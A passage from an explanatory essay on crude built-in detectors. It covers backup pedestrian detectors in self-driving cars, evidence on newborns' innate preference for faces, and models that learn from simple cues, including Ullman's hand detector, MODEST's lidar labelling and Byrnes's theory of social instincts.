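Out of 10,000 pedestrians, the pair misses 20, compared with 200 for the learned detector alone. But the pair gives more false alarms. If the learned detector gives a false alarm on 1% of empty stretches of road and the hand-built one on 3%, the pair gives one on $1-0.99\times0.97$, or 3.97%, almost the sum of the two.

If both detectors must agree, by contrast, false alarms fall to 0.03%, but misses rise to $1-0.98\times0.90$, or 11.8%. The anomaly filter in the SMIRK safety case worked this way, which is why it removed most of the false positives but added so many misses.

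Now suppose that 1% of pedestrians are in a situation that defeats both detectors, such as lying flat on the road in fog. The overall miss rates are still 2% and 10%, so among the remaining 99% of people, the learned detector misses 1.01% and the hand-built one 9.09%. The share missed by both is

$$0.01+0.99\times0.0101\times0.0909\approx0.0109$$

The pair now misses 109 people in 10,000, more than five times as many as before. The hand-built detector finds only 91 of the 200 people the learned one misses, whereas it would find 180 if their misses were independent. Halving both detectors' miss rates in ordinary situations would only reduce the total from 109 to 102, because 100 of the misses come from the shared cause.

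Engineers should therefore measure how often the backup detects the people whom the main detector misses. The published tests of *Perception Simplex* don't measure this. In the simulations, the researchers deleted the obstacle from Apollo's output and left the lidar data intact, so the simulated fault could not affect the lidar algorithm. On Waymo's recordings, they tested the algorithm without checking which obstacles a learned detector would have missed.

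Identical copies of a detector are the clearest example of systems that can fail from a shared cause. Huang and colleagues' robot runs its detection on two separate computers, so if one crashes, the other continues detecting during the roughly 40 seconds that a restart takes. This protects against a broken chip or a power failure, but if the network can't recognise a posture, it will probably fail on both computers.

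Writing one of two detectors by hand makes them less likely to fail together, because the hand-built one can't have learned the other's gaps from the same training images. Using different sensors may matter more. If a hand-built rule and a network rely on the same lidar, both will detect less reliably when spray weakens its signal. Two learned detectors might have fewer failures in common than that pair if one of them used a thermal camera.

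### The price of a false stop

False alarms matter a lot for a backup detector because the event it guards against is rare. Suppose a car has to brake for a pedestrian once every 1,000 kilometres, and its learned software misses one in 10,000 of these pedestrians. Over 10 million kilometres, it misses one person. A backup that catches nine in ten of those misses prevents an average of 0.9 collisions over that distance. If it also brakes unnecessarily once every 10,000 kilometres, it causes 1,000 false stops. If one in 1,000 false stops injures somebody, the backup would cause about as many injuries as it prevents.

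The backup might still be worth having, since a car usually does more harm to a pedestrian than to someone inside another car. But if the learned software became ten times better, the same backup would prevent only 0.09 collisions and still cause 1,000 false stops. As the learned detector improves, a backup must cause fewer false alarms to be useful, so a crude hand-built detector that was worth adding in 2018 may do more harm than good in a car with a much better learned detector.

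The danger of a false stop depends on how hard the car brakes. Suppose one car follows another by one second at 50 km/h, and the driver behind needs 1.5 seconds to react and can brake at 7 metres per second squared. If the front car brakes that hard, the other hits it at about 35 km/h. If the front car brakes at 3 metres per second squared, the driver behind has time to slow down and they don't collide. The gentler stop takes 32 metres instead of 14, so it can't replace an emergency stop when a person is close. But a car could brake gently on weak evidence from far away, then brake hard if the evidence persists. It could also check for traffic behind it before braking hard, since hard braking on an empty road endangers hardly anyone. A rider on a scooter or bicycle has less protection than a driver, and all four collisions that NHTSA linked to Zoox's unexpected braking involved a vulnerable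 road user.

Engineers who get too many false alarms can raise the threshold, let the learned software overrule the backup, or wait for confirmation. Waiting can be very effective against random errors. If a lidar scans ten times a second and each scan has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of showing a false obstacle, a false stop occurs every 100 seconds on average. Requiring the obstacle to appear in three scans in a row would cut that to about one every three years of continuous driving. In practice, false alarms are not independent, because exhaust that looks solid in one scan will probably look solid in the next.

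The car also keeps moving while it waits, but a delay can be safe if the car drives slowly enough to allow for it. Under the speed formula for *Perception Simplex*, two extra scans add 0.2 seconds and lower the published safe speed from 64 to 59 km/h. A one-second delay, like the one in Uber's software, would lower it to 42 km/h, and Uber's test car was travelling at about 70 km/h.

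## Are human infants born with a face detector?

A newborn who turns towards faces before ever seeing one has something like a hand-built detector, except that it evolved. Most psychologists accept that newborns look more at face-like patterns than at many other patterns, but they disagree about whether the cause is a template for faces or a more general attraction to certain patterns. The question is hard to settle because babies usually start seeing faces within minutes of birth.

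### Tracking a face in the first hour

In *Visual following and pattern discrimination of face-like stimuli by newborn infants*, Goren, Sarty and Wu (1975) tested 40 newborns with a median age of nine minutes. They slowly moved a drawn face, two scrambled versions of it and a blank head shape past each baby. The babies turned their eyes and heads further to follow the face than the other three shapes. The delivery staff and experimenters wore partial face masks, so the babies had seen very little of a real face.

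Psychologists largely ignored this result for more than a decade, partly because other experiments had found no preference for faces at one month. Johnson, Dziurawiec and colleagues (1991), in *Newborns' preferential tracking of face-like stimuli and its subsequent decline*, then repeated the test in two maternity hospitals. The first group was 24 newborns, on average 37 minutes old. Each lay on the experimenter's lap under a protractor while she moved a head-shaped board sideways, about 20 centimetres from the baby's face. She had shuffled the boards and could see only their backs, so she didn't know which pattern she was showing. The babies' eyes followed the face through 48 degrees on average, a scrambled face through 40 and a blank head through 21. Scrambled features therefore added 19 degrees, and putting them in the right places added only 8 more.

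The second group, 41 newborns, saw a detailed face, a face with its features in the wrong places, three dark squares where the eyes and mouth would be, and the same squares upside down. Their eyes followed the detailed face further than the misplaced features or the upside-down squares, but their head turns did not differ. They did not follow the upright squares further than the upside-down ones. The experiment therefore does not show that three dark blobs in a triangle are enough, although people often describe the newborn's template that way.

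At least one later attempt to replicate the effect failed (Easterbrook and colleagues, 1999). In the largest recent test, *Sex differences in face looking preferences at birth* (Khan, Tsompanidis and colleagues, 2026), 130 newborns saw a video of a smiling woman beside a video of swinging pendulum balls. The babies were 33 hours old on average and spent 54.75% of their looking time on the face, an effect of 0.26 standard deviations. If their scores followed a bell curve, about 60% of them looked longer at the face than at the pendulum. This supports a modest preference for the face, but the test doesn't identify the cause because a woman's face differs from a pendulum in many ways.

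### Conspec and Conlern

To explain why the preference disappears at one month, *CONSPEC and CONLERN* (Morton and Johnson, 1991) proposes that infants have two separate mechanisms. The argument is based on two tasks that gave opposite results.

In the looking task, an infant saw one pattern at a time, straight ahead, until they looked away. Fourteen five-week-olds looked equally long at a face and at three altered versions of it. Fifteen ten-week-olds looked longest at the face. Of 15 infants aged 19 weeks, 12 looked at the face *less* than at any other pattern, perhaps because a still drawing of a face had become dull. When the features moved, five-month-olds preferred the face again.

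The turning task was closer to what the newborns had done. The infant sat on an adult's lap in a chair that slowly rotated away from the picture, so the infant had to turn its head and eyes to keep the picture in view. The 38 five-week-olds followed the face furthest, while the older groups followed all the patterns about equally far. Among the five-week-olds, those aged 23 to 30 days showed the preference, but those aged 34 to 43 days did not.

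Infants seem to stop turning preferentially towards faces at about five weeks, and to start looking longer at them by about ten. If a single ability had dipped and then recovered, or if the turning task were simply more sensitive, infants should have shown the preference in both tasks at ten weeks, but they didn't show it in the turning task.

Morton and Johnson called the early mechanism Conspec. It holds rough information about how the parts of a face are arranged, which a baby has without needing to see a face first. Its only effect is to make the baby turn towards a matching pattern at the edge of vision. They suggested that it depends on structures beneath the cortex, such as the superior colliculus, which helps to direct the eyes. Conlern is whatever system then learns what faces look like, mostly in the cortex. In the simplest version of the theory, the two have no internal connection.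 Conspec turns the baby's eyes towards faces, and Conlern learns from whatever the baby looks at, so Conlern need not be specialised for faces. In the second or third month, the growing cortex takes control of looking and suppresses Conspec.

Later studies fit this timetable fairly well. *Development of Attention to Faces during the First 3 Years*, a review of experiments with still pictures, reports that newborns prefer faces, infants between one and three months mostly show no preference, and infants older than three and a half months consistently prefer faces. In *How infants direct their gaze to faces* (2025), which covers 1,585 infants aged four to seven months, older infants had a stronger preference for faces over other items. We would expect this if infants learn about faces, but it is weak evidence about what they can do at birth.

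### Faces, or anything top-heavy?

The oldest rival to Conspec is the idea that faces merely happen to suit a newborn's eyes. Any picture is mathematically equivalent to a sum of striped patterns. Along one line of the picture, the brightness at position $x$ is

$$I(x)=\sum_k A_k\cos(2\pi f_k x+\varphi_k)$$

where $A_k$ is the contrast of one set of stripes, $f_k$ is how closely they are spaced and $\varphi_k$ is where they fall. According to the "linear systems model", newborns prefer whichever picture has the most contrast at the coarse spacings they see best, and the positions $\varphi_k$ make no difference. The model predicts their preferences well for checks, stripes and bull's-eyes.

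In 1987, Kleiner tested the model on 48 newborns using hybrids of a drawn face and a lattice, each with the contrasts of one and the positions of the other. As the model predicts, the hybrid with the lattice's contrasts and the face's positions attracted the newborns no more than the lattice itself. But when the face was shown against the hybrid with the face's contrasts and the lattice's positions, they spent 69% of the time looking at the face, so arrangement matters too. Morton and Johnson took this as evidence for Conspec, though they had also found that newborns turned towards a checkerboard designed to suit newborn vision far more than towards a face.

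Turati, Simion and colleagues (2002), in *Newborns’ Preference for Faces*, pointed out a different flaw in Kleiner's comparison. The face had more in its upper half than in its lower half, while the hybrid was nearly symmetrical from top to bottom, so the babies may have liked top-heavy patterns of any kind. The researchers tested this with newborns one to three days old, using three black squares inside a white head shape.

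| Patterns shown side by side | Average looking time | Babies who looked longer at the first |
|---|---|---|
| Two squares above one, not face-like, against the same pattern upside down | 53.9 s and 37.6 s | 13 of 16 |
| Face-like, against two squares above one, not face-like | 41.1 s and 34.7 s | 9 of 15 |
| One square above two, high in the head, against a face-like triangle low in the head | 44.2 s and 22.9 s | 12 of 15 |

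The top row shows that newborns can prefer a top-heavy pattern that doesn't resemble a face. In the bottom row, babies preferred an upside-down triangle to a face-like one, but the face-like triangle was squeezed into the lower half of the head, where no real face has its eyes. A template that included the position of the features within the head would not have matched it, so the result that looks most damaging to Conspec may not count against such a template.

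The middle row is the fairest test, since both patterns were top-heavy and only one was face-like. The difference in looking time was not statistically significant, but 15 babies are too few to rule out a small preference. An experiment would need nearly 120 babies to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect the size of the one Khan and colleagues measured. So the experiment shows that a face-like arrangement adds little to the effect of top-heaviness, if it adds anything.

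*Face perception and processing in early infancy* (Simion and Di Giorgio, 2015) extends the case for general preferences. Newborns also prefer shapes whose inner elements cluster at the wider end, as the eyes do in a face. Given a photograph of a real face and a scrambled version with more features at the top, they prefer the scrambled one. The paper also describes a two-camera robot with a rule that favours patterns which match well between the two views. The robot's scores resembled newborns' preferences, though it had no built-in representation of a face.

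Changing the contrast of the patterns can help separate the two views. Under light from above, the eyes and mouth are in shadow, so a mechanism that evolved to find faces should respond to dark patches on a lighter surface. A preference for top-heavy patterns should be just as strong with light patches on a dark surface. In *Newborns' preference for face-relevant stimuli*, Farroni, Johnson and colleagues (2005) tested both. Newborns looked longer at the upright pattern than at the inverted one when the patterns had black squares on a white head, but showed no preference with white squares on a black head. When the researchers put a small black square inside each white one, like a pupil in an eye, the preference returned, with an average of 17.3 looks at the upright pattern and 12.1 at the inverted one. All the upright patterns were equally top-heavy, so top-heaviness can't explain these results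 by itself.

Simion and Di Giorgio reply that the absence of a preference is weak evidence, and that reversing the contrast might make it harder for newborns to pick out the squares as figures against a background. The results with "pupils" don't fully rule this out, because the pupils were also dark figures on a light ground. Reversing the contrast of top-heavy patterns that don't look like faces would be a more decisive test. If newborns still preferred those patterns, the need for dark features would be specific to faces.

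Brain recordings add some support for a face-specific mechanism. Buiatti and colleagues (2019) measured newborns' electrical brain responses. *At First Sight* (Ronga, Poles and colleagues, 2025) reports that face-like patterns produced an enhanced response in that study and other top-heavy patterns did not. This is compatible with Turati's middle row, because a baby's brain can distinguish two patterns without the baby preferring either.

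### Testing before birth

The newborns in Turati's experiments had been seeing faces for days, and even Goren's had been looking around for a few minutes. Testing before birth would rule out this experience. Reid, Dunn and colleagues (2017), in *The Human Fetus Preferentially Engages with Face-like Visual Stimuli*, shone three red dots through the abdomens of women in the last third of pregnancy and watched 39 fetuses by ultrasound. They moved the dots sideways from the centre of each fetus's view, five times with two dots on top, as in a face, and five times with two at the bottom. The fetuses turned their heads towards the face-like arrangement 1.14 times on average (about 44 turns in total) and towards the inverted one 0.52 times (about 20).

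Scheel, Ritchie and colleagues (2018), in *Methodological problems in a study of fetal visual perception*, challenged the study's method and analysis. As The Daily Beast's *The viral fetuses recognize faces theory is wrong* explains, they doubted that enough light reached every fetus, and Reid's team had not checked whether the fetuses' eyes were open. They also noted that only 21 of the 39 fetuses turned more often towards the upright triangle than towards the inverted one. This may still be better than chance, because many of the other 18 could have turned equally often towards both, which is likely when most fetuses turned only once or twice. The full data would show how many did, but Reid's team had not released them.

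Blur is a more basic problem. Reid and colleagues estimated that each dot spreads into a disc with a diameter of

$$2\,t\tan(\arccos 0.98)\approx0.41\,t$$

after passing through tissue of thickness $t$. At 30 millimetres, that makes a disc 12 millimetres wide. If the dots are 15 millimetres apart, as they were in a later version of the experiment, the discs begin to merge once the tissue is thicker than about 37 millimetres. Reid and colleagues took the formula from a review by Steven Jacques, a specialist in how light travels through tissue, who then co-signed the critique and thought the triangles might look more like egg-shaped blobs. Reid's team answered that even a blob would be top-heavy or bottom-heavy. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that fetuses respond to *something*, but it gives up the claim that they respond to a face.

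The person holding the light also knew which way up the triangle was. The blogger Neuroskeptic asked in *Visual Face-preference in the Human Fetus?* whether that person might have pressed harder in one condition. Reid thought this unlikely, since pressure should make a fetus move more in general, not turn towards the light.

*Fetal eye movements in response to a visual stimulus* (Donovan, Dunn and colleagues, 2020) examined 94 ultrasound scans and found that fetuses moved their heads and eyes in response to such a light. A follow-up with nine fetuses also reported more head turns towards face-like patterns. But according to *The domestic chick as an animal model of autism spectrum disorder*, it did not find the difference between upright and inverted patterns that was the main result in 2017.

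Ronga and colleagues counted movements of the lens of the eye instead of head turns, because a fetus has little room to turn its head late in pregnancy. They adjusted the brightness of the light to the thickness of the tissue, and had the scans scored blind. At 26, 31 and 37 weeks, the researchers saw more eye movements when the triangle was face-like. They recruited 20 fetuses at each age, but compared the three ages using only 9, 8 and 9 of them. They excluded most of the younger ones, mainly because large body movements spoiled the images. The tissue was up to 68 millimetres thick, which is enough to blur the dots together by Reid's formula. A fetus that moves its eyes more during a pattern is also not necessarily looking towards it.

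Both teams also used bright dots on a dark background, and Farroni and colleagues had found no preference in newborns for patterns with that contrast. Reid and colleagues cite a computer model that responds most strongly to bright dots on a dark background. But if fetuses and newborns respond to opposite contrasts, they may not be using the same mechanism. The fetal studies are intriguing but much weaker evidence than the newborn ones.

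### Chicks and monkeys that had never seen a face

Researchers can raise animals without showing them any faces, which they can't do with children. *The Evolution of Social Orienting* (Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues, 2011) gives this as a reason to test newly hatched chicks alongside human newborns. Chicks that have never seen a face prefer face-like patterns, and *Face detection mechanisms* reports the same for tortoises. Simion and Di Giorgio note that chicks, like human newborns, need the right contrast to show this preference.

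In 2024, a team at the University of Trento recorded from single neurons in week-old chicks that had never seen a face. Some neurons responded to three dots arranged like two eyes and a beak. Neuroscience News' *Innate Brain Mechanism for Face Recognition Discovered* reports that these neurons did not respond to single features or to the same dots in other arrangements. This is the clearest evidence that an animal's brain can pick out a face-like arrangement before the animal has seen a face. "Face recognition" in the headline is too strong, because the neurons distinguished a face-like pattern from other patterns, not one face from another. The neurons were also in a region that researchers compare to the prefrontal cortex of mammals, so the finding doesn't confirm Morton and Johnson's idea that the newborn's preference comes from beneath the cortex.

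Monkeys are closer relatives of humans, but the evidence from them is more complicated. Sugita (2008) raised Japanese macaques for months without letting them see a face. According to the review *Face processing in animal models*, the monkeys still preferred faces, both human and monkey. After seeing only human faces or only monkey faces, they came to prefer the kind they had seen. Experiments with three-week-old rhesus macaques raised without faces also suggest a coarse early representation of faces that exposure refines.

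Arcaro and colleagues (2017) scanned the brains of rhesus macaques raised without faces and did not find the patches of cortex that, in other monkeys, respond mainly to faces. This is compatible with Sugita's result, because a monkey could turn towards faces using a crude mechanism elsewhere in its brain, while the face patches form only after it has looked at many faces. In Morton and Johnson's terms, Arcaro's monkeys could have had Conspec, but they had seen no faces from which Conlern could learn.

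The two studies do conflict on looking preference, however, because Arcaro's monkeys, unlike Sugita's, did not prefer to look at faces. The early preference may have faded with age, as it does in human infants, but then it should have faded in Sugita's monkeys too. The two teams used different species and different tests, and either difference could explain the conflict. Experience with faces seems necessary for the face patches, but it is less certain that a preference for faces can last for months without that experience.

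### What newborns start with

Human babies are very probably born with a bias that draws their eyes to faces. The newborn experiments alone can't rule out that babies learn this preference very quickly after birth, but Morton and Johnson found no sign of such learning. Among 41 newborns, the slightly older babies did not prefer the face more strongly than the younger ones. Together with the evidence from chicks, this makes an inborn bias the best explanation.

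"Inborn" here means only that the baby doesn't need to have seen faces after birth, so genes need not specify a picture of a face. *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy* describes a computer model in which activity that the nervous system generates by itself, before any light reaches the eyes, shapes a preference for faces.

The bias is only loosely tuned to faces. A preference for top-heavy patterns accounts for much of it, though the results on contrast and the brain recordings suggest that it is somewhat more specific to faces than that. It is not specific to human faces. Simion and Di Giorgio report that newborns show no preference between a human face and a monkey's when the two match in contrast and detail, and that a preference for the human face appears about three months later.

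A crude bias can still work well in the right surroundings. Farroni and colleagues argue for judging it by how reliably it directs a newborn to faces in everyday life, even if some patterns might fool it in a laboratory. Suppose that in one day a face comes close to a baby 50 times and other conspicuous objects come close 200 times. If the bias draws the baby's eyes to 80% of the faces and 5% of the objects, it produces 40 looks at faces and 10 at objects, so 80% of the looks are at faces. If objects came close 5,000 times, the same bias would produce 250 looks at objects, and most of the looks would be wrong. Newborns can rely on a poor detector because adults keep bringing their faces close, which gives the baby many good examples for learning more accurately what a face looks like.

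Turning towards a face is also different from knowing whose it is. *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy* describes one set of experiments in which newborns preferred their mother's face to a stranger's only if they had heard her speak since birth. Babies evidently have to learn to recognise their mother's face, though they can do so very early.

The bias is not a form of moral concern either. Morton and Johnson stress that their results don't show that newborns have any conception of what a face means. A newborn will look at three black squares on a board, which have no interests, and there is no evidence that the bias would draw the baby's eyes to a person whose face is hidden.

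## Can a crude built-in detector teach a learned idea of a person?

A detector that treats three black squares as a face would be a poor safeguard on a moving car, but it might be good enough to start a learning system off. Morton and Johnson proposed that babies have such a detector, Conspec, which only turns their eyes towards faces and leaves the rest to learning. The method is worth using in a machine only if the learning system comes to recognise people whom the crude detector misses. Computer models have done something like this with hands and traffic. The idea that it also explains why people care about each other is much more speculative.

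### Learning about hands from things that move

Hands are hard to learn to recognise from unlabelled video because they are small, constantly change shape and rarely stand out. In *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts*, Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012) built a model that starts from a single cue they call a "mover" event, in which something moving touches something still, which then moves or changes.

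The software divides the picture into cells 30 pixels square and registers an event when a cell goes through this sequence:

1. The cell stays the same for at least two seconds.
2. Motion flows into it and out again within a second.
3. It stays the same for another two seconds.
4. It now looks different from before.

A hand can trigger the rule even though the rule contains nothing about fingers, skin or people. When a hand picks up a cup, the cell that showed the cup now shows bare table, and that change triggers the rule. A ball that rolls through the cell doesn't trigger it, because the table looks the same afterwards.

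At each event, the model cuts out a patch around the cell and labels it as a hand. About 65% of the patches do contain one. Ullman and colleagues trained a standard classifier on 2,500 of these patches and 2,500 counterexamples from the surrounding areas. When this classifier reported a hand, it was right 97% of the time, but at that setting it found only 2% of the hands. It recognised little besides grasping hands.

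The model then learned to detect more hands in two ways. It followed each detected hand for up to two seconds, which gave it pictures of the same hand in other shapes. It also learned where hands usually are in relation to the face, shoulders and arms. If an unfamiliar shape appeared at the end of an arm in a familiar pose, the model added that shape to its examples, which then helped it find hands when the arm was in an unfamiliar pose. After three rounds, it did almost as well as the same software trained on hands that people had marked.

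The choice of cue mattered a great deal. Ullman and colleagues compared mover events with more general ways of picking out interesting parts of a video:

| Cue | Share of 2,500 patches that contained a hand |
|---|---|
| Looks likely to be an object of some kind | 0.2% |
| Stands out visually | 0.5% |
| Typical of pictures of people | 1.8% |
| Moves | 16.8% |
| Mover event | 64.7% |

They also tried training on videos people had taken of their own hands, as a baby might learn from watching its own. At the setting where the resulting detector found 2% of freely moving hands, only about 15% of its detections were correct.

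The model also learned from mover events to estimate where someone is looking. People usually look at an object just before they grasp it, so at the start of each event the model found the face and labelled it with the direction from the face to the event. Hands cause most of these events, but the model doesn't need to have recognised a hand first. For a new picture, it found the ten most similar labelled faces, using Dalal and Triggs's edge histograms, and averaged their directions. On people it had never seen, it was nearly as accurate as two human observers. The researchers had dropped 80 of 887 images because the software found no face or both observers were wrong by more than 30 degrees, which made the test slightly easier.

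Ullman and colleagues describe all this as learning without supervision, which slightly overstates it, since the model relied on a ready-made face detector. It also had only about 65 minutes of video from fixed cameras, mostly showing a few actors handling objects or moving their hands. The mover rule would be useless for a camera on a car, because almost nothing in the picture stays still for two seconds.

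### Labelling traffic by what has gone

*Learning to Detect Mobile Objects from LiDAR Scans Without Labels* (You, Luo and colleagues, 2022) uses a different rule for self-driving cars. If a car drives down the same street on several days, the buildings will be there every time, but the pedestrians and most of the vehicles will not. The paper's system, MODEST, compares the lidar scans from each pass and picks out whatever does not appear in all of them.

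For any spot in the scan, let $P_t$ be the share of all the nearby lidar points that come from pass $t$, out of $T$ passes. The persistence score is

$$\tau=\frac{-\sum_{t} P_t\ln P_t}{\ln T}$$

With four passes, a wall that returns 50 points each time gets a quarter of its points from each pass and scores 1. A pedestrian who appears on only one pass scores 0. A car parked in the same place on three of the four passes scores 0.79, so the rule may well treat it as part of the street.

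MODEST groups neighbouring points with similar scores, discards the persistent groups, and draws boxes around the rest. It then throws out boxes that are underground, floating or far too big. The remaining boxes serve as labels for training an ordinary neural network. The trained network labels the scans again, the persistence rule removes boxes that look like background, and a new network trains on the result. Yurong You and colleagues repeated this relabelling and retraining up to 40 times.

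The networks were tested on streets not in the training data. The table shows the largest share of each kind of road user that a network could find within 80 metres.

| Training labels | Cars | Cyclists | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule's boxes | 54.6% | 50.5% | 10.2% |
| After 10 rounds of relabelling | 72.6% | 60.7% | 42.5% |
| After 40 rounds | 81.4% | 62.9% | 42.1% |
| Human labels, same collection | 83.6% | 67.5% | 53.8% |
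| Human labels, different collection | 73.6% | 56.7% | 33.5% |

The result for cars is the best evidence here that a learner can go beyond its built-in cue. The rule cannot pick out a car that was parked in the same place on every pass, but the network can, because that car looks like others that did drive away. According to You and colleagues, this works because the rule's errors are inconsistent. It misses a car in one scan and finds a similar one in the next, so the network has no pattern of mistakes to copy and learns what the cars have in common. Sutton's complaint that built-in knowledge holds systems back also applies less here, because the rule supplies examples without limiting what the network can represent.

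The network copies mistakes that the rule makes consistently. For example, the rule draws boxes around only the part of an object that the laser hit, and the trained network also draws its boxes too small. Boxes that are too small are only inconvenient for a car's planner, but a consistent failure to label some kind of person would be disastrous.

The network was worse at finding pedestrians than cars. It found 42% of pedestrians, nearly 12 percentage points fewer than when trained on human labels from the same collection, and it did not improve in the last 30 rounds. A version of the system that made no use of the repeated drives at first found 4.9% of pedestrians. After ten rounds of training on its own output, it found only 0.5%, even though it had got better at finding cars. A network that rarely reports pedestrians produces few pedestrian labels, so the next network trained on those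 labels reports even fewer.

The persistence rule protects against this to some extent. Average precision for all road users after ten rounds was 57.3% when the rule removed background at every round, compared with 48.9% when it made only the first set of labels. But the rule can also classify a person as background if they sit begging in the same doorway every day. Even if the network learned to recognise seated people elsewhere and put a box around this one, the rule could delete that box from the next round's labels.

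MODEST also puts pedestrians, cyclists and lorries into one class of things that might move, so it never learns what a person is. It would need another cue to tell the three apart.

### Byrnes's theory of social instincts

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, thinks the brain uses built-in cues of this kind to attach feelings to learned ideas. His paper *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) divides the brain into two parts. The "Learning Subsystem", which includes the cortex, starts with almost no knowledge and builds up a person's understanding of the world. The "Steering Subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified circuits. These circuits can react to a skittering shape or a face-like blob, but they don't contain concepts such as "colleague" or "insult". The cortex learns such concepts as unlabeled patterns of activity, which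 those circuits can't interpret.

Byrnes's solution is a set of learned predictors that sit between the two. Each one receives signals from the cortex and tries to predict one built-in reaction, such as the jolt of alarm at a spider. Byrnes doesn't commit himself to a formula, but a standard learning rule of this type is

$$p=\sum_i w_i x_i,\qquad \Delta w_i=\eta\,(s-p)\,x_i$$

where $x_i$ is how active concept $i$ is, $w_i$ is the strength of its connection, $p$ is the prediction, $s$ is the actual reaction and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Suppose that only the concept "spider" is active, the reaction is 1 and the learning rate is 0.5. The prediction goes from 0 to 0.5 after one spider, then to 0.75 and 0.875. After that, a friend's remark that there is a spider behind the sofa activates the same concept, and the predictor can set off the alarm by itself, with no spider in view.

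Other people's feelings are harder, because no built-in circuit can observe them directly. Suppose Anna meets Zoe, who is stressed. In Byrnes's account:

1. Anna has a predictor that learned from her own life which concepts go with being stressed. It learns only while she is attending to her own body.
2. Zoe's face, voice or movement triggers a "social attention reflex" in Anna's brainstem or hypothalamus. For a fraction of a second, it turns her attention towards Zoe and away from her own bodily feelings.
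3. Anna's concept of stress becomes active because Zoe looks stressed.
4. The predictor responds as usual, and the steering circuits treat its output as information about Zoe. The learning rate is zero at that moment, so Anna's own calm doesn't weaken the connection.

The steering circuits then produce a reaction, which Byrnes suggests depends on how pleased or displeased the other person seems ($q$), whether the observer's brain currently marks that person as a friend (positive $f$) or an enemy (negative $f$), and how much seems to be at stake ($a$). Roughly, the reward is $a\times f\times q$. Zoe's distress therefore feels bad to Anna if Zoe is a friend but good if she is an enemy, so an engineer who copied this circuit into a machine would copy spite as well as compassion.

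Much of this is conjecture, as Byrnes says. He is confident about the two subsystems, the built-in cues and the predictors. He is fairly happy with the account of how Anna reads Zoe's feelings, but calls the specific social instincts "much more new and speculative". Nobody has found the circuit for the social attention reflex. To look for it, Byrnes proposes finding an innate face detector in the brainstem and checking each area it sends signals to.

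Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience*, whose author proposed a related idea in 2016, is sympathetic to the theory but calls it "far from validated in its details". It cites a 2023 study that found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes expects evolution to have put its specialised circuits. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron that send signals to different compartments of a learning centre. Both findings are consistent with a brain that has many built-in teaching signals, but neither shows whether a reflex briefly turns Anna's attention away from her own feelings, which the account of empathy requires.

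### Could genes point at the idea of a person?

Byrnes's theory needs this indirect route only if genes can't wire a feeling directly to the concept of a person. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that they almost certainly can't. He compared the genome to a programmer who wants an AI system to value trees. The system will learn a concept of a tree, but before training nobody knows which of its internal signals will stand for trees, so the programmer can't write code that refers to them. The same problem applies to genes and a concept such as death, which each brain has to learn for itself.

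Turner's argument allows for built-in detectors that work on raw sensation. The cells that carry signals out of the retina are in predictable places, so genes could wire a detector for cute faces to them and have it trigger a reward. Everything beyond that would have to be learned. As evidence, Turner cites people born blind. Their brains use the visual areas for other things, so their concept of a person probably forms somewhere unusual, yet they care about other people as much as anyone. This is also evidence against relying too heavily on a face detector to explain human concern. Any built-in cue that matters for that concern must have substitutes, such as voices or touch.

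Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objected that this makes the newborn mind too blank. Twin and family studies find that many values, including political and religious ones, are moderately heritable, and that the heritability of behavioural traits tends to rise with age. He argued that it should fall with age if people acquired these traits mostly by learning.

Heritability is less informative than it sounds. It is the share of the variation in a trait that goes with genetic variation:

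$$h^2=\frac{V_{\text{genetic}}}{V_{\text{total}}}$$

Genes build feet, but the heritability of having two feet is close to zero, because most people with fewer than two lost one in an accident. Conversely, a trait can be highly heritable without any gene specifying it. Suppose genes make one child get more pleasure than another from other people's approval. Over the years, the two will seek out different friends, jobs and beliefs. Their adult values will then be heritable, and the effect will grow with age, as Byrnes pointed out in reply to Miller. The twin studies do rule out a theory in which everyone starts with identical rewards, but Turner's argument doesn't assume this.

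Miller also objected that genomes build hands and immune systems by processes nobody fully understands, so our failure to imagine how they could build a fear of death proves little. Turner replied that genes would have to locate where a brain computes death without advance information about how that brain organises its concepts. He expected evolution to have found easier ways to make an animal fear death, if there were any. Byrnes added that the concept probably involves different neurons in different people. These points make the task harder but not impossible, and Turner himself put the chance that genes do this for several such concepts at 3%, after earlier estimates of 4% and 8%.

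One critic suggested that the genome could store a few examples in compressed form, such as ten rough images of trees. Once the brain had developed, it could find the neuron that responded most strongly to all ten and attach a feeling to it. The examples would only have to pick out the right concept from those the brain had already formed, not define a tree. Turner accepted that this could work in theory but doubted that evolution had done it.

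Unlike a genome, engineers can examine a network after training. They can show it a thousand pictures of people and look for internal signals that respond to them. Turner's obstacle is therefore less serious for machines, but engineers who use only a few examples can still pick out the wrong concept. Ten pictures of standing adults fit "person", but also "upright figure" and "something wearing clothes".

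### When the learner keeps the cue

A crude cue can pick out the wrong thing, as it sometimes does in young geese. Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling fixes on a conspicuous object nearby and then follows it. The object is nearly always its mother, but goslings have also fixed on boots and boxes.

In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes sketches how this could work in goslings, though he says he hasn't read the research on imprinting deeply. A crude visual circuit responds to anything roughly mother-like and triggers a predictor to learn whatever is in view. When the critical period ends, the error signal drops to zero permanently. The gosling then has a detailed idea of one particular object, much more precise than the cue that taught it. A better learner would make that idea more accurate, but it would not correct the mistake if the object was a boot.

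Because a gosling stops learning early, nothing it meets later can corrupt its idea of its mother. MODEST keeps retraining, which lets it correct early mistakes but also lets errors build up. A machine that learned about people from a crude cue would need some way to revise what it had learned if its early surroundings had been unusual, for instance if everyone it met in its first month wore an orange vest.

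Another danger is exaggerated stimuli, artificial objects that fit a built-in cue better than the real thing does. Herring gull chicks peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food, and the biologist Niko Tinbergen found that they pecked even more at a thin red rod with white bands. Similarly, human newborns turned far more towards a checkerboard designed for their eyesight than towards a face.

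Ullman and colleagues predict a related error from their model. Infants who often saw a mechanical device moving objects should come to expect it to behave like a hand. In monkeys, brain areas that normally respond to hands might even come to represent the device.

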